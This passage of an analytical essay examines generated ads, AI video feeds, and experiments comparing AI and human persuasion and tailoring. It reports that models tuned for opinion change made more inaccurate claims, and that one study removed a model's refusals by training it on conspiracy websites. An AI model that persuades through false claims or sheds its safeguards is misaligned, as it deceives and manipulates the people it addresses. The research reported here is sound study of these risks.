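Even this 0.96 percent may not come entirely from the new videos, because the full system also included reward training, which changes both the recommendation model and the generator. A cleaner test would keep the recommendation model the same and switch only the generated videos on and off. Cheng and colleagues don't report the test's length, number of participants or margin of error. With a margin like the one in Baidu's test of generated ad descriptions, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 percent.

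The result resembles the small gains at Baidu and JD.com, which also added generated content to systems that already had many alternatives. At Kuaishou's size, 1 percent of ad revenue is a lot of money, but it is far from the jump in potency that critics predict.

The effect of an individual video could be larger. Cheng and colleagues don't say what share of the ads shown were generated. If a tenth were, those ads must have earned nearly 10 percent more than the ones they replaced. The test also doesn't separate the value of matching a video to an interest from the value of having more videos for each product. To separate them, Kuaishou could generate the same number of ads for the same products without using the predicted IDs.

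Twenty judges, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, compared finished videos. They preferred the system's version 52.9 percent of the time and a version from a fixed production process 34.4 percent of the time. Both versions were machine-made, so this comparison doesn't show how the videos would do against human-made ads.

### What "personalised" means here

Predicting a viewer's interests takes about a tenth of a second, but producing the video takes about three minutes. Nobody scrolling through a feed will wait that long, so Kuaishou makes the videos in advance and stores them under their semantic IDs. When the recommendation model predicts what a viewer wants, one of three things happens:

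- If the store has a video with the right content and style, the viewer sees it at once.
- If it has the right content in a different style, the viewer sees that version, and the missing style joins the production queue.
- If it has neither, the viewer sees the video with the closest IDs, and the system queues a new one for later.

A viewer whose history prompts a new video sees something else while the platform generates it. When the video is ready, the platform shows it to viewers with similar predicted interests.

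Cheng and colleagues illustrate the system with a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in young mothers' lifestyles, baby care, household essentials and good value. Many people fit that description, and if the model predicts the same IDs for two of them, they can see the same ad, even if one has a newborn and the other a toddler. The models that make the video receive the IDs and the product information but not the viewer's history, so they can't use any personal detail that the IDs leave out. Liu and colleagues' experimental image generator, by contrast, used individual users' histories.

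The groups may still be much narrower than the five that Lu and colleagues used for product images, because there are so many possible IDs. But the recommender still selects from a pool of finished videos, and the generator fills the gaps that the recommender finds. Kommers and colleagues expected a similar result from cheaper production, with content made for audiences too small to have attracted a human creator. Shared videos also leave stored copies that an auditor could examine.

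### A shop page written for each customer

Text is much cheaper to generate than video, so a company can write it separately for each customer. *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American grocery service Instacart does this for its shop pages. Previously, staff wrote section headings such as "Dairy", which any customer could see. In the new system, a language model reads a customer's purchase history and household preferences and writes headings such as "Flavor builders for weeknight meals". Another model chooses search terms for each heading from a list of 300,000. The shop then uses these terms to find products, removes any that don't fit, and ranks the rest.

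Only the headings and the way they group the groceries are new. The products come from the existing catalogue, so this is still selection, with generated text to guide and present it.

In an A/B test with hundreds of thousands of users, customers added 2.7 percent more items to their carts per page view, but only 1.0 percent more per visit. If both figures cover the same traffic, people viewed about 1.7 percent fewer pages per visit. The change probably helped them find things rather than holding their attention for longer.

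Personalisation reduced the average number of products found per section from 18.0 to 15.6, though a larger share of them suited the heading. Hasani and colleagues warn that there may be too few products to display in a very specific section. Like Kuaishou, Instacart stores the generated material before customers need it, and page load times did not increase.

### Feeds that contain only AI video

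In September 2025, Meta launched a feed of AI-made videos, and a few days later OpenAI launched one in an app for its video generator, Sora. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) described its feed as a place to watch videos, make new ones and remix other people's. Users made the videos with the companies' tools, and according to Fortune (2025), both apps recommended videos based on what people had already engaged with. The feeds therefore selected from a pool of AI-made videos rather than generating a new one for each viewer.

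Most people who tried Sora soon stopped using it. In *State of Consumer AI 2025*, Moore and Moore (2025) report more than 12 million downloads by December. They cite an estimate from the data company Sensor Tower that fewer than 8 percent of users still used the app after 30 days, compared with more than 30 percent for the top consumer apps. The blog RCTV cites Sensor Tower data that put the figure at 1 percent, and reports that monthly downloads fell from 3.33 million in November to 1.13 million in February 2026.

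Estimates of daily use differ. The Wall Street Journal reported a peak of 1 million daily users and a later fall to below 500,000, according to Kotaku. But TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) gives 3 million for March 2026. The Journal's lower estimate fits the other data better. If 8 percent of 12 million downloaders had stayed, that would be about a million people, and not all of them would have opened the app every day.

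OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI closed it mainly because it wanted the computing power for coding and business products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which also draws on the Journal's reporting, lists copyright problems and worries that low-quality videos would damage the company's brand as other reasons. OpenAI later made a plan to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

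*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed Sora because of the computing power it used, although the headline suggests that Sora was too addictive. The app OpenAI's chief executive couldn't stop watching was TikTok. He had started using it as research for Sora and deleted it after a three-hour session one Saturday.

Vibes has survived, but its audience is hard to measure. Çelebi's *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (2025) gives that figure for mid-October 2025 for the Meta AI app, which contained the feed. Moore and Moore put the app's daily users at 4.2 million in mid-December, with most of the growth outside the United States. Both figures include people who opened the app only to use its chatbot. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) reports that people were generating more than ten times as many images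 and videos in the app as when it first launched, but this doesn't measure how much people watched.

Meta later tested Vibes as a separate app. It cited "strong early traction" but gave no numbers, according to Techmeme's *Meta confirms it is testing a standalone app for Vibes*. In summer 2026, AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimated that the Android version had 1.4 million installs but only about 136,000 monthly users. That estimate excludes iPhone users and anyone who watches Vibes inside the Meta AI app, but there is no sign that people find the feed hard to stop watching.

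This is evidence against the prediction that AI video feeds would quickly become far more addictive than TikTok. It is weaker evidence about a generator trained to maximise watch time, because neither company is known to have built one. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the feed's ranking also favoured creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and users could tell it what they were in the mood for. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers said that 70 percent of returning users made videos. If so, Sora was partly a creative tool, and people may have left because they ran out of things to make.

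### What a unique video would cost

Sora's losses give a rough idea of the cost of generating short videos. It was losing about $1 million a day, and users could make about five free 10-second videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. With between 500,000 and 1 million daily users, it lost $1 to $2 per user each day, or 20 to 40 cents per video if everyone made five. The cost per video was probably higher, because many people would have made fewer than five and subscriptions paid for part of the service. Prices may have fallen since early 2026, and Cheng and colleagues don't say what a Kuaishou video costs.

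An hour of viewing takes 360 ten-second clips. At 20 cents a clip, a feed made for one person would cost $72 an hour. If 10,000 people watched each clip, the cost would fall to less than a cent an hour per person.

A generated video pays for itself only if the extra revenue it brings covers the cost of making it. If showing an ad earns 1 cent and a generated version earns 10 percent more, the extra revenue is a tenth of a cent per showing, so a 20-cent video needs 200 showings to break even. If the gain is only 1 percent, it needs 2,000. A video that only one person will see would have to be hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, or far more effective than anything in Kuaishou's test.

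Speed also affects how much equipment a platform needs. A production line that takes three minutes per video and makes one at a time can finish 480 a day. Making one video a day for each of 400 million people would take more than 800,000 lines. If each video went to 10,000 people, 84 lines would be enough.

If the platform only wants to match a viewer's lasting interests, the three-minute delay matters less than the cost, because it could make tomorrow's videos overnight. But a viewer can watch 18 ten-second clips in three minutes, so a new video can't respond to what that person did a moment ago. Khraishi and colleagues describe a feedback loop that takes seconds, which would require either much faster generation or choosing among versions made earlier. Cheng and colleagues plan to speed up their video models and move towards making videos on the spot.

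Even if generation were instant and free, a platform would have a reason to show the same video to many viewers. It can measure the click rate of a video shown to 10,000 people and compare it with the rates of other videos, but whether one person clicks is almost no evidence of how potent a video is. The platform can still combine results from many unique videos to learn which features work, though it has to rely on a predictor to judge each one.

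## Is model-written persuasion stronger than human persuasion?

Kuaishou's test and the advertising trials counted clicks, purchases or revenue. In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, then measure how far their opinions move or how much they give to charity. The researchers already have these people's attention, so the results show how strongly content affects people after they click but reveal little about what makes them click. However, the experiments do compare models with skilled human persuaders, and one of them measured how much a model gains from choosing among its own candidates.

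### Conversations and single messages

That study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The conversations covered 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. They could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

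Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of conversing with it. These messages moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinions 2.9 and 3.6 points further. The researchers report this advantage as 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, although their point estimates for GPT-4o imply 48 percent. In a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

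Feeds mostly show finished messages, so the lower figures are a better guide to how persuasive a generated post could be. Only a system that can reply could gain the extra points.

Larger models were more persuasive in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training added about 1.6 points. But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the same increase added only 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. That is more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. For single messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that each increase in size helps less than the last.

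### Picking the best of twelve replies

To find more persuasive replies, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much a person's opinion would change. The chatbot then used best-of-*n* selection at every turn, writing at least 12 possible replies and showing the participant only the one this model scored highest.

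| Models | Replies per turn | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (Llama 3.1, small and large) | 12 | 2.3 points |
| Frontier models, second experiment | 12 | −0.1 points (no reliable effect) |
| Frontier models, third experiment | 20 | 0.8 points |
| Frontier models, both experiments | 12 or 20 | 0.6 points |

Without selection, the open models moved opinions by 7.3 points and the frontier models by 9.8. Selection made the open models about a third more persuasive and the frontier models only about 6 percent more. It raised the small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

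Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that a frontier model's replies vary too little for choosing among them to help. If a model writes 12 arguments for cheaper train fares and they all open with the same statistic about commuters, it hardly matters which one the participant sees.

The earlier formula, in which the gain is correlation times spread times the expected best of *n*, gives a rough estimate of the difference. The expected best is 1.6 spreads for 12 replies and 1.9 for 20. Dividing the gains by these numbers leaves correlation times spread, which is 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the frontier models in the third experiment. This treats a whole conversation as one choice, so only the ratio means much, but it implies that correlation times spread was about three times as large for the open models' replies.

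A less accurate predictor seems an unlikely explanation, though it would produce the same pattern as a smaller spread. The predictor had learned from GPT-4o's conversations, so it should have been at least as accurate for GPT-4o as for Llama. The frontier models also had not reached a limit on how far people will move, since the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the study reached 15.9 points.

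The test may understate what selection can do, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect choosing among replies to different prompts to work better. By the formula, going from 20 to 1,000 replies of the same kind would add only about 0.6 points for a frontier model.

### Training a model to persuade

Developers can also change the generator itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

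Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with imitation. They started from a small Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped the refusals. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one argument had changed people's ratings more than the other.

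Their 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues from one of five sources:

| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion, on the study's scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy sites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on winning and losing pairs | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments multiplied the model's effect by about 2.6, once the change produced by neutral text is subtracted. The next stage, training on pairs, added no detectable effect. One explanation Dalmiere and colleagues offer is that the pairs came from the same dataset as the arguments in the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

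GPT-4 did not beat neutral text, which is odd because GPT-4o's short messages moved opinions by 6 points in the British study. GPT-4 is also an old model, and Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance. Their study is better evidence about the stages of training than about how persuasive current models are. Part of the gain may also come from correcting poor argumentation that the model picked up from training on conspiracy websites.

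### More claims and more false claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the models different instructions and found that telling them to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective, and giving the model personal data about the participant added less than half a point. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

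Many of these claims were false. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

- Selecting the highest-scoring replies lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points.
- The newer, more persuasive GPT-4o made 12.5 points fewer accurate claims than the older version.
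- The most persuasive combinations made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The predictor's score rose with expected opinion change and included no penalty for falsehood.

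Someone who changes their mind because of an invented statistic would probably object if they found out, so this kind of persuasion is close to an exploit, even if nobody intended to deceive. A sound argument can change opinions just as much, so a system that maximises opinion change can't distinguish between the two. A system that maximises clicks has the same problem.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

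Until recently, comparisons usually found models and people about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and results varied widely between studies.

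One of the seven was *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, conversations with Claude changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher. In the second, a newer Claude was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

Newer models have since proved more persuasive than advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the first four models raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault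 stopped the advertisement from playing, so the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from the researchers' 2025 study.

The advantage on immigration is 50 percent, about the same as the advantage of a conversation over a message from the same model, so the format alone could explain it. The format wouldn't explain why the older chatbots were only as persuasive as advertisements, but those chatbots also wrote much less. They wrote a median of 281 words per conversation in the second 2025 experiment, compared with 614 in the first 2026 experiment.

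Claude models were the most persuasive in both 2026 experiments and Grok the least. In the later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Telling the model to rely on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The best instruction for one model can evidently be a poor one for another, so anyone searching for persuasive prompts has to repeat the search when the model changes.

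### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders who, unlike an advertisement, could also reply. People in the UK exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and the researchers compared how much each kind of partner changed their opinions.

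The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
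| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last two leads use different averages for the AI. The lead before coaching was 6.0 points when measured the same way as the lead after coaching. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

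Searching for better human persuaders didn't close the gap either. The tournament started with 1,154 people, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. This top group was 2.5 points more persuasive than random workers, though its members also had more practice and better pay. Across 318 estimates for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

People in the same group had a spread of only about 0.7 points. The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters is about 6.6 times that. If the normal distribution held that far out, it would take about 29 billion debaters, as many as there are videos on YouTube, to find one who matched the AI.

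But the AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited some of the AIs to about 55 words and made them wait 92 seconds, their lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. Because length and speed changed together, the test can't show which mattered more.

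The AI's lead over human debaters in live conversation doesn't imply that a generated article would beat the best human articles available to a feed. The debaters had to compose every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text. When the AI wrote as little and as slowly as they did, it was no more persuasive. A columnist, by contrast, can spend a day on 300 words, which a recommender can then show to a million people.

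However, a recommender can't match a model's live replies, because it can only select existing content. Nobody has already written a 300-word answer to the objection a user typed a second ago.

### Donations and petitions

In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasion with real money instead of ratings on a screen. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers had to work in writing, so the result may not hold for conversations on a doorstep.

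Models can also get people to sign petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people and real petitions that required a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations' effects on opinions and on signatures were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate link could have been missed. But the instruction to provide information about the issue, one of the best for changing opinions, was the worst of the eight for signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while an instruction that combined all the strategies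 raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Success on one measure is therefore weak evidence of success on another. A generator trained to change minds might be poor at getting people to act, and one trained on signatures might learn to find and prompt people who already agree.

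### Would people listen without being paid?

Sceptics reply that these effects depend on a captive audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how large the effect of a video advertisement would be outside a survey, if viewers couldn't skip it. The median estimate was 14 percent of the effect in the survey, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. These are guesses, but they come from people who work with such experiments.

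If the same discount applied to everyone, the AI would still be ahead of the debaters, but both effects would be smaller. The comparison with advertisements is less reliable because a conversation, unlike an advertisement, needs a willing partner. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages.

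Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. They assumed that the chatbot would be as effective as in the survey but that the advertisement would have only 1 percent of its survey effect, the lowest of the experts' guesses. With the median guess of 14 percent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

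*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The AI that beat the debaters was about 1.6 times as persuasive as they were, a difference that a post would more than make up for by reaching twice as many people.

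Some people also suspect that paid participants just give the answers they think researchers want. The follow-up to the debating study suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because some of the change lasted. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and the overall influence depends heavily on how often people have them.

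Companies that already have an audience can get people's attention more easily. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A campaign has to pay to start each conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot doesn't, because its users start them.

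## How much does tailoring to one person add?

A company whose feed or chatbot people use every day knows a good deal about each of them. Many warnings about generated content assume that it could use this knowledge to write something more effective for each viewer. But people use the word "personalisation" for at least three different practices:

- **Matching** means choosing, from messages that already exist, the one that works best on people like the viewer. This is selection, so it doesn't need a generator.
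- **Writing to a profile** means composing a message for someone with particular traits. A copywriter can do this for six types of customer. But ten traits with only three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, and only a generator could write for all of them.
- **Adapting in conversation** means responding to what the person has just said. A human can do this with one person at a time, but doing it with millions requires a generator.

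### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose a campaign has two ads, and half of its audience is young and half is old. The ads move opinions by these amounts:

| | Younger viewers | Older viewers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4 points | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| Ad B | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

If everyone sees ad A, the average gain is 2.5 points. If younger viewers see A and older viewers see B, the average gain is 3 points, which is 20% more. But an experimenter might instead compare these matched ads with mismatched ones, showing B to younger viewers and A to older viewers. Tailoring would then seem to double the effect, because the mismatched ads gain only 1.5 points on average.

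Comparing a viewer's own version with one tailored to someone else shows whether the match matters. To measure how much tailoring adds, the experimenter must also compare the viewer's own version with the best single message for everyone.

The earlier formula for selection gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the part of a message's effect that varies from person to person has a spread *k* times as large as the spread of the messages' average effects. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the predicted and true values of this personal part. If everything follows a normal distribution and the company already knows the averages, tailoring multiplies the gain from selection by

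√(1 + *ρ*²*k*²)

With *k* = 0.5, perfect knowledge of each person would increase the gain by 12 percent, but a correlation of 0.3 would increase it by only 1 percent. Even with *k* = 1, a correlation of 0.3 would add 4 percent. Tailoring therefore adds much only when people differ widely and those differences can be predicted well.

### Matching tested ads to groups

The largest gain from tailoring in political research came from selecting ads, without generating any. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested video ads for two policies, an immigration bill and universal basic income. In the first round, more than 23,000 people each either watched one ad or received only basic information. The study then used these results to train a model to identify which ads worked best on which people.

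In a second round, more than 5,000 new participants saw a random ad, the best single ad from the first round, or the ad the model chose for them. A control group again received only basic information. According to MIT News, choosing the ad by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

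One reason extra characteristics may not help is that they divide the data into small groups. Suppose 11,500 people test 20 ads, with 575 viewers per ad. Dividing each ad's viewers by a characteristic with three values leaves about 190 per group, and dividing them by four such characteristics leaves about seven. A model can share information between similar groups, but there is still little evidence about what is special to any one of them.

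### Writing to a profile

The two best-known experiments on model-written tailoring seem to contradict each other. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that tailoring worked. The researchers had OpenAI's models write ads and political appeals for people with particular personality traits or moral values. For example, participants compared an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one written for someone "reserved and quiet", and more extraverted people tended to prefer the first. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

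Most of these tests compared messages for different types of people, so they show that tastes differ but not that a tailored ad works better than a good ordinary one. Only the last study included ordinary ads. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the most extreme personality trait of each of 297 participants. People who first saw a tailored Rome ad said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw an ordinary one, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $230. When the same people rated both versions, the difference was $58. There was no reliable difference for the sneakers.

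The ordinary ads were also a weak baseline, because Matz and colleagues used five outputs from a one-line prompt without testing which was best. In the examples they published, the ordinary Rome ad has about 70 words and the tailored ones have roughly 95 to 120, so some of the gain may have come from the extra detail. Nearly all participants fell into one of six types, each defined by a high or low score on one of three traits. A travel company could therefore have written six ads in advance and matched them to customers.

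Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included both comparisons. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political arguments for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others read one tailored to incorrect characteristics, or one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. These are the effects compared with a control group that read nothing:

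| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to incorrect traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 8.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 points | 4.2 points | 11.9 points |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 points | 1.0 point | 8.4 points |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Weighted average | 4.8 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |

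On average, messages tailored to the reader did 1.4 points worse than untailored ones, but chance could explain the difference. The data are compatible with anything from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. Messages that used nine of the reader's characteristics were no more persuasive than messages that used one.

In the NATO test, the correctly tailored message had almost six times the effect of the incorrectly tailored one, but the message without tailoring had a larger effect than either. If the test had compared only the two tailored messages, tailoring would have looked very effective.

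The two studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad was and how much they would pay, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured how much people agreed with the policy after reading. Someone can find an argument appealing without changing their mind. Even in Matz and colleagues' research, a preregistered study that showed each person only one version found an effect on ratings but no reliable effect on willingness to pay.

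The personal data differed too. After the null result came out, Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that simple demographics were a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point but disputed the second, arguing that party, age and race strongly influence political opinions and, unlike personality scores, are available to real campaigns.

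How much tailoring adds may also depend on the subject. A trip to Rome can be about museums for one person and nightclubs for another, but there are fewer ways to argue for sanctions. Matz and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the weaker results with sneakers.

Other research on written messages points to a small effect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched political ads to personality in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a scale. The comparison is again with mismatched ads, whereas Argyle and colleagues compared customised messages with a single generic one and found no clear advantage.

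If tailoring does work, warning people about it may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political ads, and the matched ads kept their persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

### Personal data in a conversation

The strongest evidence for tailoring by a model comes from short written debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 participants with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human or AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

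Compared with human debaters who had no personal data, GPT-4 with such data had 81 percent higher odds of producing greater agreement with its side. Without the data, GPT-4 had 22 percent higher odds than the same human debaters, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who didn't, though they had little time to use it.

The 81 percent figure combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and of tailoring. Dividing the two results, 1.81/1.22, gives about 49 percent higher odds from tailoring alone. This difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the odds.

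Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their far larger study of political conversations. They tried three methods:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further facts, such as age, party and how important the person thought the issue was.
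- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's possible replies.

Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring contributed roughly 5 percent of the effect. The instruction to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as tailoring.

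This small gain is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts' null result, which had a margin of error of up to 0.8 points, but it is harder to reconcile with the debate result. The winner's curse may explain part of the difference, since the debate study was much smaller. The format may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. A chatbot that writes long replies can include several arguments and doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

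In both studies, the chatbots without personal data could still read what people wrote. Someone who types "I can't afford higher taxes" reveals more about how to persuade them than their age or education would. A model can therefore adapt to a person without having a profile of them, which may partly explain why conversations persuade people more than single messages do.

Researchers still disagree about how much personalisation adds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call the findings conflicting and suggest that this is partly due to differing definitions. The November 2026 review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* describes recent evidence for AI-driven tailoring as stronger than that from early experiments.

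### Personalised videos on WhatsApp

Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor tested tailored video by sending ads over WhatsApp to more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online shop that sells eco-friendly products. One group received a video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a script tailored to each customer's past purchases. A second group received a personalised image with text, the usual format for WhatsApp marketing, and a third received a generic video.

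Zaino reports that the personalised videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percent higher than the personalised images and 6.5 percent higher than the generic video. The second figure is the better estimate of what tailoring added, because both groups received a video.

Zaino doesn't give the underlying click rates or say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If each group had 7,000 people and a tenth of them clicked on the generic video, a relative gain of 6.5 percent would be about 45 extra clicks, few enough to be due to chance. A gain of 6.5 percentage points would be 455 extra clicks.

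Each person received only one message, so the clicks may also reflect the novelty of a video that seems to address the viewer personally, a possibility Kumar and Kapoor raise. The shop's marketing team controlled the content of the messages and used AI to produce the videos, not to work out what would appeal to each customer. The experiment therefore tested the effect of customised production, not whether a model can find a person's weak points.

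### Why the gain may be small

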